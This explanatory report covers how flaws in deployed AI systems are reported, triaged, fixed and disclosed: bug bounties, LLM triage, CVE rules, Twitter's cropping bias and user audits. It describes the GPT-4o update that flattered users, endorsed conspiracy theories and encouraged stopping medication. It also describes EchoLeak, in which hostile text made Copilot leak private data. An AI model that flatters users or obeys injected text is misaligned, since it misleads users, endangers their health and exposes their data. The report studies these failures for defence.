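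GitHub kept its public bug bounty open but now reserves its highest payouts for researchers with a good record. GitHub (2026) pays $10,000 for a critical vulnerability in the public program and at least $30,000 for one in a private program. Researchers qualify for the private program with one finding rated critical, two rated high, four rated medium or seven rated low. Previously, anyone could earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical finding, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

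During 2025, the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations, received many confident reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. They closed their bounty on February 1, 2026, and returned to the HackerOne platform in March. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the invented reports had almost disappeared by then, but that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In May he said the team was getting more than one a day, most of them long and detailed. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that his wife had become worried about his working hours.

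Better reports did not reduce developers' work, because most still did not describe vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reviews 45 findings from an AI scanner. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no security consequences. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it described. Among curl's other reports earlier in the year, about 43% described ordinary bugs. Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), put the time needed to assess a report at hours to days, with good reports taking longer. Fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick.

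This may partly explain why Google called the vast majority of the automated submissions it received invalid, while Stenberg praised the quality of those he received. A bounty program can reject an accurate description of a bug if an attacker can't gain anything from it. The DEF CON panel similarly sent back reports of real failures that were not significant.

Organizations that scan for flaws can help developers by checking findings before sending them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. This puts the work of checking on the organization that runs the scanner, which seems fairer than leaving it to volunteers like Stenberg.

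### Can language models screen reports?

AI might also help developers read reports. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, of which reviewers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. They asked two language models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, to sort reports into valid and invalid, and trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on four-fifths of the reports to do the same. They then tested all three on the remaining fifth by comparing the models' answers with the reviewers' decisions.

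GPT-5's judgments matched the reviewers' 82% of the time, but a program that accepted every report would have scored 86%. GPT-5 caught only 28% of the invalid reports, and it often accepted plausible descriptions of things outside a company's rules.

For each new report about information disclosure, the most common category, Zheng and colleagues then retrieved up to three similar past reports and gave them to GPT-5. If reviewers had rejected one of these, GPT-5 also received the reason. In a separate test, they gave GPT-5 the company's list of eligible products.

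| Method | Reports tested | Invalid reports caught | Valid reports wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | All categories | 28% | 9% |
| DeepSeek | All categories | 44% | 15% |
| RoBERTa, trained on past reports | All categories | 43% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | Information disclosure | 29% | 13% |
| GPT-5 with the product list | Information disclosure | 33% | 23% |
| GPT-5 with past examples | Information disclosure | 86% | 11% |
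| GPT-5 with both | Information disclosure | 86% | 21% |

Past examples clearly improved the filtering, while the product list mostly made GPT-5 reject more good reports. However, far more of the public reports are valid than is typical of the reports reviewers see. In a queue of 1,000 reports of which 600 are invalid, the version with past examples would remove about 514 bad reports and 44 good ones if its error rates stayed the same, leaving 442 for people to read. That would greatly reduce a triage team's work, but the good reports it removed might include the one about the leak at the clinics.

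The software company Elastic built a more elaborate system after receiving more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 600 to 850 in a normal year. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* explains that an AI agent first works through eight steps, which include checking who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person would already have the access it provides. A second agent scores the severity before seeing the first one's answer. If the two fundamentally disagree, the report goes to an engineer. Otherwise the system may try to reproduce the problem on a temporary computer, isolated from the company's network, that shuts down after 30 minutes.

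Elastic's system matched human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports, at a typical cost of about $2 each. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes per report. The agents needed many rules specific to Elastic's products, because much of what outsiders report as flaws is intended behavior. In over 30% of cases, early versions repeated the sender's description without checking it. The agents cannot contact researchers or take any other outside action, because a report can contain hidden instructions to the agent reading it. A person makes the final decision on every report.

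HackerOne lets AI agents close clear duplicates, spam and other simple reports. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) reports that submissions in the third quarter of 2026 were 130% higher than a year earlier, and that agents now process nearly half of all submissions. By HackerOne's own measurements, the agents are at least as accurate as its human analysts on the simple cases. If the researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it. A first-time reporter, unlike an experienced one, may not know to comment and may take the rejection as final.

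For security flaws, an ordinary program that gives a definite answer is often a better check than a language model's opinion. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt leads XBOW, an automated tool that has reported 285 vulnerabilities and topped HackerOne's US rankings. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he credits its success to checking findings with such programs, and advises against trusting language models to confirm a vulnerability. The clinics could test for the leak by planting a fake patient's record and using a program to search the assistant's replies for it.

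Automated screening could make it even harder for the man who stammers to get his report accepted. Elastic's system requires stronger evidence in categories where reviewers have accepted few reports before, which makes sense for a mature software bounty. If an AI developer copied this rule, complaints of bias would need stronger evidence from the start, simply because earlier bounties had excluded them and few had been accepted.

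### Filters and newcomers

Companies can also limit who may send a report. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system for any larger online event, partly to block people whose claims contradict their own data. Reputation is easy to check and probably predicts quality, but it may influence reviewers more than it should. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The sender with the higher reputation had the better result in 60% of them, the sender with the lower reputation did better in 25%, and the rest were ties. When their trained model rated a report as very likely invalid, reviewers were also more likely to overrule the model if the sender had a high reputation.

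These figures do not prove favoritism. HackerOne raises a researcher's reputation when a company accepts a report, so success leads to reputation as well as the reverse. Zheng and colleagues' example compares reports to two different organizations, which may have had different rules. Experienced researchers may also include better screenshots or videos, which a comparison of text would miss. Still, a company could remove the doubt with very little effort by hiding the sender's reputation until after the first decision.

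GitHub's public program gives researchers who lack the required reputation up to four initial submissions. That is enough for someone with one solid finding, but a beginner whose reports each have a 20% chance of being valid would have a 41% chance of using all four without success (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). HackerOne now requires people to prove their identity before submitting to a paid program. This makes it harder for banned users to return under a new name, but it may deter people who fear an employer or a government.

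A refundable deposit would discourage mass submissions more directly. Suppose a company charges $10 per report and returns it if the report is valid. Someone who sends 50 automated reports, of which one is valid and earns $250, would lose $490 in deposits, for a net loss of $240. A careful researcher with one report risks only $10. But $10 is a lot of money in some countries, and charging patients to complain about a clinic's AI assistant would be hard to defend.

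Requiring proof is fairer because the developer judges the report rather than the person who sent it. GitHub accepts AI-assisted reports but asks for a working demonstration of real harm, and Google now prefers short reports with little more than what is needed to reproduce the problem, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. The researcher with the leaked record can meet this standard by sending the exact sentence that caused the leak. Proving a problem that shows only in a failure rate requires a set of fair trials, which outsiders often lack the access or permission to run.

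Much of the difficulty comes from using the same requirements to decide who gets paid and whose report gets read. HackerOne already separates the two to some extent, because people who have not proved their identity can still report vulnerabilities to programs that don't pay. An AI developer could do the same for complaints of bias by asking for a controlled comparison before paying a bounty, while still accepting a short letter as a reason to run its own.

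## How is a confirmed flaw fixed, and who checks the fix?

After confirming a flaw, developers usually try to stop the harm first and repair the cause later. For the leak at the clinics, they could cut the assistant's connection to the patient database within an hour, then spend weeks working out why it had displayed a stranger's details. The table lists the main responses, starting with those that change the system least. The times are rough estimates because developers publish little about how long repairs take.

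| Response | What it changes | Rough time | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or new documentation | What people expect of the system | Hours to days | Developer or deployer |
| Filter | Which messages reach the model, or which answers reach the user | Hours to weeks | Developer or deployer |
| New instructions | The written text that steers the model in one product | Hours to days | Whoever built the product |
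| Rollback | The version in use, which goes back to an earlier one | Hours to days | Whoever hosts the model |
| Retraining | The numbers the model learned in training | Weeks to months | Developer, or a deployer with access to the model |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Who may use the system, and for what | Hours, though a replacement may take months | Developer or deployer |

A warning helps only people who read it and can act on it. If the clinics ask patients to check the date of every booking, some patients will catch a wrong one. But patients can't prevent a leak of their records by being careful.

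Filters are a common emergency repair, but they miss some attacks and block some harmless messages. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to extract records and wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary messages. If the assistant gets five such attempts and 10,000 ordinary messages a day, the filter will block about 100 harmless messages a day to stop about five attacks. It may still not stop a determined attacker. Someone who tries 100 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

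New instructions are quick to write, but a model does not always follow them. They can also affect more than intended. For example, an assistant told never to discuss another person's appointment may refuse to tell a mother when her child is due at the clinic. A safer fix for the leak would be to make the database connection return only the logged-in patient's record, because the model would then have no other records to reveal.

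Rolling back to an earlier version restores behavior the developer already knows, which is why OpenAI did so in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. But a rollback also brings back any flaws the update had fixed, and it doesn't help if the earlier version has the same problem. Retraining can correct the cause, but the model may learn the new examples too narrowly and still fail on different wording, or too broadly and start refusing harmless requests.

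Withdrawing a hosted system reliably stops the harm it causes, but it also removes everything useful the system did. A partial restriction is often better. For example, the clinics could send any caller the assistant has trouble understanding to a receptionist. The man who stammers could then book his appointment the same day, long before anyone had established whether the assistant was biased.

### Why passing the reported cases proves little

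The obvious first check is to rerun the cases in the report. If they still fail as often as before, the fix has not worked, but passing proves very little. The tester found 30 date errors in 200 requests. If the assistant's date errors are random, most of those 30 requests would come out right on a second run even if nobody had changed anything. An engineer could also retrain the model on those exact requests, so that it got all 30 right but still got other dates wrong.

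The developer therefore needs new requests of the same kind that the people who made the fix have not seen. If the repaired assistant gets 10 of 200 new requests wrong, the error rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16, and the improvement is almost certainly real. If it gets 22 wrong, the rate has fallen by 4 points, but the interval runs from about 3 points worse to 11 points better, so the fix may have done nothing.

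Confirming that a rare flaw is fixed takes many more trials. Suppose n independent attempts produce no leak. The highest leak rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. After 150 clean attempts, p is about 2%, the same as the leak rate before the repair, so that many attempts are barely enough to show any improvement. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean attempts, and the test should include different wordings of the attack as well as the original.

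A developer also has to check whether the fix broke anything that used to work. Software engineers do this by rerunning the same set of tests after every change, which they call regression testing. Suppose the clinics make the assistant wait through a longer silence before hanging up. Before the change, it hung up on 30 of 200 test calls from people who stammer and 6 of 200 from other callers. If the new counts are 8 and 6, the change has helped. If they are 30 and 28, the gap has almost disappeared, but only because the service has become worse for other callers. The clinics should therefore look at each group's failure rate as well as the gap, and check that the longer wait has not made calls tiresome.

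These tests have to run again whenever the model changes. A developer can replace the model behind a hosted product while the clinics keep the same filter and instructions, which may not work as well with the new model. Some of the tests should also stay private, because if the next model is trained on them, it may score well from memory.

The developer's staff have the best access for checking a fix, but they have an interest in closing the case. The person who reported the flaw often understands it better than anyone and has less reason to accept a weak repair. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) add some pressure to fix the flaw fully, because any insecurity left by an incomplete fix can count as a new vulnerability with its own entry in the public catalog.

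AI now writes some repairs too. At a July forum on ordinary software held by the CVE Program (2026), Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-written fixes under discussion needed no changes from a person. People still reviewed every fix. Other participants said that organizations could not repair vulnerabilities as fast as AI was finding them, and that incomplete fixes were adding to the work.

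### Who has to act

Suppose a software company built the booking assistant on another company's model and sold it to the clinics. The model's developer can retrain it. The software company, often called an integrator, can change the instructions, the timer and the database connection. The clinics can warn patients, change whatever settings the integrator offers or switch the assistant off.

The developer can plausibly argue that the integrator gave the model too many records, and the integrator can plausibly argue that the model ignored its instructions. It makes sense for whoever can stop the harm soonest to act first and settle the cause later, so the clinics shouldn't leave a leaking assistant running while its suppliers argue.

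Security coordinators have already faced this problem with internet-connected devices, which, like AI systems, combine parts from several suppliers. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of difficulties from a 2014–2015 study of such devices, and CERT/CC now considers many of those difficulties common to AI systems. CERT/CC could not tell which suppliers to contact about its notice on gradient descent. FLARE-AI can route a report to CERT/CC, but its form does not yet track how a flaw passes from one product to another through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), a connection to a hosted model or shared training data. Longpre and colleagues leave that tracking to future work.

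CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says 40 years of disclosure practice have often shortened the time between finding a software vulnerability and fixing it, but warns that machine-learning vulnerabilities are often fundamentally different. One example is a flaw in a model whose weights have been released. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, warn users and remove the old download, but it cannot delete existing copies and may not know who has them. Models that others have fine-tuned from the old weights may also have the flaw, and each one that does needs its own repair.

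Ordinary software on people's own machines has a milder version of this problem. In August 2026, the vulnerability database GCVE listed a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of components for building AI agents, and advised users to upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later. Users who don't upgrade remain exposed, but they have good reason to upgrade because the flaw endangers their own computers. If the flaw in a released model is that it helps people do harm, the people who most want that help will prefer the old version, and they can also remove any filter that came with it.

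### When an AI flaw gets a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier is a public catalog number that lets developers, customers and security staff know they are discussing the same vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many of them are software companies that number the vulnerabilities in their own products. The CVE Program forbids them to accept or refuse a case solely because it involves AI. To get a number, a flaw must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, so the caller could not get one for his complaint however well he proved it.

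Most jailbreaks probably fail the test. The rules advise against giving a number to a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. A filter for harmful requests seems to be an imperfect technique of this kind.

The CVE program has taken some time to work out how its rules apply to AI. In December 2024, a member of the CVE Board (2024), which approves the rules, called guidance urgent because outside organizations might otherwise decide what counted. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) was reviewing a draft playbook from its AI working group, which stressed that most problems arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues that when malicious code runs as a model is loaded, any CVE belongs to the framework, the software that loads the model. This is practical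 because a framework has maintainers who can release a patch, but it offers little help with harmful behavior that a model learned in training.

A developer cannot keep a publicly known vulnerability out of the catalog by ignoring it. The numbering authority closest to the product, often the developer itself, gets the first chance to number it. If that authority refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization has to decide whether the vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another authority to number it. Under the rules, authorities are also to assign a number if they still can't decide after a reasonable effort. However, the rules only recommend that a company disclose a vulnerability that could cause significant harm. A company that finds and quietly repairs a flaw in its own hosted model may therefore leave no public record.

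A flaw common to many AI products can be split across several entries in the catalog. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one number, but products with separate code should get separate numbers even if the same attack works on all of them. A product that uses another company's component unsafely also gets its own number if a safe way to use the component exists. With separate entries, each company can see what it has to repair, but someone looking for a weakness common to many models would have to connect the entries.

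AI companies also find vulnerabilities in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which these companies could assign CVE IDs to the vulnerabilities themselves. People would have to validate the findings, and the companies would have to notify the supplier before publishing and, where feasible, propose a fix.

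### EchoLeak, from report to public notice

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot reveal private data without the user clicking on anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw on its own servers in May, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on June 11, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and thanked Aim Labs for its responsible disclosure.

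Microsoft assigned the flaw's CVE number itself. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* puts the flaw in the same broad family as SQL injection and tags the product as existing only as a hosted service. Customers can learn from such records that their data was at risk, even when they have nothing to do. Google and Microsoft had both announced "no action" CVEs for cloud services in 2024, and the CVE Board discussed the idea that December.

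The case is a good example of coordinated disclosure, though the repair was not especially fast. The repair took between 90 and 150 days, depending on the exact dates in January and May. Under Project Zero's usual deadline, Aim Labs could have published between April 1 and May 1. Publishing before the fix would have exposed customers, who could not patch Copilot themselves, but a firm deadline might have made Microsoft move faster.

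The repair also covered only one product. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, notes that similar attacks had already worked on a dozen others. He expects the problem wherever a system combines private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Removing one of the three is a more reliable repair than blocking the reported message.

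### Deadlines, response times and refusals

The CVE Program leaves disclosure deadlines to the organizations involved. Project Zero's schedule suits software that runs on users' machines, but the extra time it allows for installing a patch is little use for a hosted model. Ninety days may be too short for retraining, but a developer can usually add a filter or restrict a feature in that time. No deadline is long enough for everyone to replace their copies of released weights, so a developer has to publish a warning knowing that some people will keep using the flawed model.

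Companies' promises about response times vary widely. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies that make AI products and found that 96 of them, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Of the 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI vulnerabilities, 65% gave a concrete timeline for responding. Only 31% of the policies that did not mention AI made any commitment about timing, ranging from "within 90 days" to as soon as possible. Promising to respond does not commit a company to repairing the flaw, and the study did not measure whether companies kept either kind of promise.

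Companies rarely publish how many reports they decline, so their stated policies are the best available evidence. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies listed each type of AI problem as eligible or ineligible.

| Type of problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
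| Prompt injection (hijacking a model with hostile text) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies most consistently accept reports of problems that resemble ordinary security breaches or threaten their own intellectual property. Eight companies excluded AI problems because the report would show too little impact, and seven because they expected the behavior from a model. Five cited problems that nobody could reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low, and only two said no patch was possible. The last figure probably understates how much the difficulty of repair matters, since Google separately told researchers that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

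Accepting a report does not guarantee a repair. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several companies that hidden changes to text could disrupt their commercial language systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

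## What do ordinary users notice, and do reporting tools capture it?

Unlike security researchers, who look for flaws on purpose, ordinary users come across them while doing something else, and they can rarely tell from one odd result whether they have found a fault or had bad luck. Sometimes a user posts the result, others try the same thing, and together they work out what the system does, a process called user-driven auditing. It depends on people being able to run their own tests and compare results, which is easy on a public website but hard on a clinic's phone line.

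### Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm

In 2018 Twitter began cropping photos automatically so that more posts would fit on the screen. Its algorithm was trained on recordings of eye movements to predict where people would look first. It scored each region of a picture and centered the crop on the highest-scoring point.

On September 18, 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague. Twitter's preview cropped the picture to Madland's face, even after he switched the order of the two men. By Monday the thread had become a controversy, and users were testing how the algorithm cropped people of different races, genders and ages, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). One popular test put Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a tall image, with white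 space between them, so the preview could show only one face. It showed McConnell's whether he was at the top or the bottom. Other users objected that a smile or glasses might be the cause, and one suggested darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's to find out.

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 11,323 tweets about the cropping case from 10,160 people, about 94% of whom posted only once. The researchers labeled 1,800 tweets from this and three other audits by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier labeled 69% of the cropping tweets as emotional reactions, about 10% as offering evidence and under 6% as proposing an explanation.

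| Audit | Tweets | Most common kind of tweet | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 11,323 | Emotional reactions (69%) | Twitter retested the algorithm and changed the product |
| ImageNet Roulette, an art project that exposed offensive labels in a set of training images | 2,813 | Evidence (52%) | The set lost about 600,000 images |
| Portrait AI, an app that made people of color look white in painted portraits | 1,440 | Evidence (73%) | The app's description gained an apology, but the fault remained |
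| Apple Card, a credit card that gave one man 20 times his wife's limit | 2,408 | News and information (85%) | A New York regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination |

Li and colleagues argue that the emotional tweets were useful because together they attracted journalists, who pressured the company. The Portrait AI case fits this view, since it had the largest share of evidence, little press coverage and no repair. But four cases are too few to show that publicity matters more than evidence. Portrait AI also seems to have had only one developer, who may have lacked the means to retrain it.

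Twitter had checked its cropping algorithm for bias before launch. Staff put two faces in one image, recorded which face scored higher, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups, such as white and Black or male and female. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), Twitter reported that these tests had shown no racial or gender bias, conceded that it should have published them, and promised more rigorous ones.

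Twitter published the new results in May 2021 in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*. The algorithm favored white people over Black people by 4 percentage points, choosing the white face about 54 times in 100 instead of 50. The gap was 7 points among women and 2 among men.

The original test was probably too small to detect this. In 200 trials, an algorithm with no preference would choose the white face from 43% to 57% of the time by chance, so a result of 54% would have looked normal. A test of that size has about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 4-point preference. The original test also did not compare Black and white women separately, where the gap was widest. Measuring each group separately is called disaggregated evaluation.

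Users' examples showed Twitter where to look but were a poor guide to the size of the problem. Twitter's larger test supported only one of their three suspicions, the one about race. Even there, the Obama and McConnell pictures made the preference look almost total, when it was closer to 54 to 46. Users had also posted examples in which the algorithm preferred men to women, but on average it preferred women by 8 points. The third suspicion came from crops centered on women's chests or legs. In a sample of 100 images of men and 100 of women, Twitter found that only about three crops per 100 missed the head, and those landed on things like the number on a sports jersey.

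Twitter decided against retraining the algorithm because even a perfectly balanced one would prevent people from choosing how to present themselves. From May 2021, its mobile apps showed photos of standard proportions in full and let users preview a picture before posting it.

### A bounty for bias

Twitter then held a contest for outsiders to look for other biases in the same algorithm. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the contest opened on July 30, 2021, with $7,000 in prizes, and that Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams of the company's machine-learning ethics team led it. Participants received the model and the code that turned its scores into crops, so they could run thousands of tests without posting any pictures.

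The organizers had the most trouble writing the scoring rules, which had to be specific enough to compare entries and broad enough to cover harms nobody had thought of. They gave different numbers of points to different types of harm and also scored participants' explanations of why a harm mattered. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the results. The winner changed features of faces and found that the algorithm gave higher scores to slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. Others found that it rarely chose people with white hair and that it chose English text over Arabic in memes. Twitter's own tests had covered only race and gender.

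Several people reported similar harms. A security bounty would normally treat the later reports as duplicates, but repeated reports of bias are useful confirmation. Twitter concluded that its image-cropping algorithm had often learned its biases from the eye-tracking data. The cropping rule made them worse, because a face that scored only slightly higher than another got the whole preview.

AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the contest but noted that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures from a dummy account. The systems that order the timeline or match users to advertisements stayed closed. The five prizes averaged $1,400, far less than companies pay for a serious security flaw. Twitter had also already decided to stop relying on the algorithm, so the contest carried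 little commercial risk.

### What stops companies from acting on users' reports

Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI products. Nine interviewees had studied users one at a time, and eight had run focus groups. Nine had reached more users by paying crowdworkers, who do small online tasks, or by collecting feedback inside the product. Several wanted to show colleagues users' own words, and one said that bad experiences persuaded business owners better than graphs did.

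All 12 had trouble combining the reports. When companies pay people to label data, they usually accept the majority's answer and drop anyone who keeps disagreeing. But in a search for bias, that person may be the only one who recognizes the problem. Suppose 100 people review a translation and only three speak the dialect in question. If all three find it insulting and nobody else does, a majority vote approves it 97 to 3.

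They also had to give their managers numbers. When developers asked one participant what percentage of users were unhappy, the participant could offer only "a complex story", which a product manager called "distracting and counterproductive". The participant also needed large-scale evidence to get approval for studies with new communities, but none existed because the company had never counted those communities as users.

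Eight of the 12 said their companies took some users more seriously than others. One called it a matter of "yelling power" and admitted that complaints from a large group at a major research institute would come before those of a single user at a community college. Six worried about publicity. At one company, users had looked for the worst output they could get and turned it into a story for social media instead of reporting it.

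Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing the deadline from coordinated disclosure. This seems fair to both sides, although a loose group of users cannot promise to keep a secret as one researcher can. The people they interviewed cared about fairness and mostly worked for large companies, so the average product team probably does less with users' reports than these teams did.

### WeAudit, a tool for comparing and reporting

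Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, tried to solve some of these problems with a website for testing image generators. They first watched 11 people, aged 18 to 80, look for harmful pictures with an ordinary interface. All of them struggled to explain what was wrong with an image, even when they sensed something was. Seven industry practitioners also told the researchers what they needed to learn from a report: what the user saw, why it was harmful, and to whom.

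In the main study, 45 students at a US university spent 40 minutes testing the image generator Stable Diffusion, and could then discuss their findings online for three weeks. They filed 164 reports.

| Step | What people did | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Compare | Viewed the results of two requests side by side | 74% of reports compared different requests |
| Learn from examples | Read cases from earlier expert audits, with reasons | People who read more examples filed more reports per request, but often copied them closely |
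| See others' topics | Checked which groups and harms others had covered | 12 of the 45 said it steered them toward neglected topics |
| Report | Described the output, the harm, who suffers and what a repaired version would look like | 31 of the 45 said the form helped them express or understand the harm |
| Verify | 84 crowdworkers judged whether the reports made sense | On average, 80% understood why the reporter saw harm |
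| Discuss | Commented on one another's reports | 17 people left 62 comments, including reasoned disagreements |

Comparing pictures side by side seems to have been the most valuable step. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to the pictures for "Indian people," which were clearly better quality. But every student used WeAudit, so the study cannot show how many of these problems they would have found without it.

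The tool did less to broaden what people looked for. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, even though the website showed people which topics others had neglected. In a few cases, the whole research team understood a report but most of the crowdworkers verifying it did not, possibly because few of them belonged to the reporter's group. A company that filtered reports by crowdworkers' votes could therefore discard the kind of report it had asked users to provide.

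All ten practitioners who reviewed the results found the reports useful for understanding and reducing harm. Several liked the explanations of who was harmed, and one valued the box that users ticked when a problem concerned their own identity, because it added credibility without asking for detailed personal data. They also wanted severity ratings and help summarizing large numbers of reports. Deciding how to pay users was difficult because students tried about five sets of requests for every report they filed. Paying per report would ignore most of that work, while paying for time would reward people who only pretended to test.

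One practitioner said comments expressing surprise showed which problems would attract attention on Twitter, so developers could repair those first. Deng and colleagues object that this puts a company's reputation ahead of the people harmed. None of the practitioners built the model in question, so their enthusiasm does not show that such reports lead to repairs.

The man who stammers could use the comparison step himself. He and a friend who speaks fluently could each call the clinics 20 times, ask for the same kinds of appointment and note when the assistant hung up. If it hung up on 12 of his calls and one of his friend's, the clinics would find that hard to ignore, although two people are too few to represent everyone who stammers and everyone who speaks fluently. They would also have to cancel every appointment they made.

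### Thumbs-down, content report and appeal

Few people would go to that much trouble over a chatbot's answer. They usually have a pair of buttons beneath it. Clicking thumbs-down records that a user disliked the answer. In a content report, a user alleges that the answer broke a rule, for instance on violent or sexual material, and asks the company to examine it. In an appeal, a user asks the company to reverse a decision about them, such as closing their account.

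A thumbs-down takes only a second to give, but it contains very little information. If the clinics' assistant had such a button, a patient might press it because the date was wrong, the reply was rude or no appointment was free. The company can count these ratings without reading the conversations, so it has no particular reason to reply. This may be why Barton-Cooper and Gleave heard nothing back.

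A content report gives a reviewer more information, but it suits individual outputs that are objectionable in themselves. A polite, well-written answer that is worse for one group than for another breaks no obvious rule. WeAudit's form is better suited to reporting bias because users state who is harmed and can attach a comparison. Two of the practitioners who reviewed it hoped such reports would give them information that data on user preferences doesn't.

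After an appeal, a company has to tell the user at least whether the account is open again. But it can act on ratings and content reports without ever telling the people who sent them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) lists two ways to inform users: a public notice of the problem and the changes made, and a message to the people who reported it. A reference number and a short note after a repair would take little effort.

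### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 users' ratings helped to cause a fault in ChatGPT, usually called sycophancy. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25. Within days people were complaining online that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Dai and colleagues describe posts in which it supported conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

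OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a model update led to sycophancy. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

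An invented example shows how a change in weighting can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users approve of the honest answer 60% of the time and the flattering one 75%. If both signals count equally, the honest answer wins by 0.75 to 0.725. If the main signal's weight falls from 50% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.73 to 0.72, and training pushes the model toward flattery. This can happen even if no user wants a dishonest assistant, as long as people enjoy agreement slightly more often than correction. Users also rate an answer before they have seen the results of following it.

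OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests of behavior, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had used in training, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that users enjoyed. Some expert testers did say that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the favorable numbers over their impressions and released the update, which it now calls "the wrong call". Practitioners interviewed by Deng and colleagues had described the same habit of trusting numbers over accounts of what was wrong.

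OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. It changed the model's written instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some updates early, and block a release based on testers' judgment even when the metrics are good.

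This last promise is probably the most important, because collecting more thumbs-up ratings would only have measured approval more precisely.

### Why some faults spread on social media

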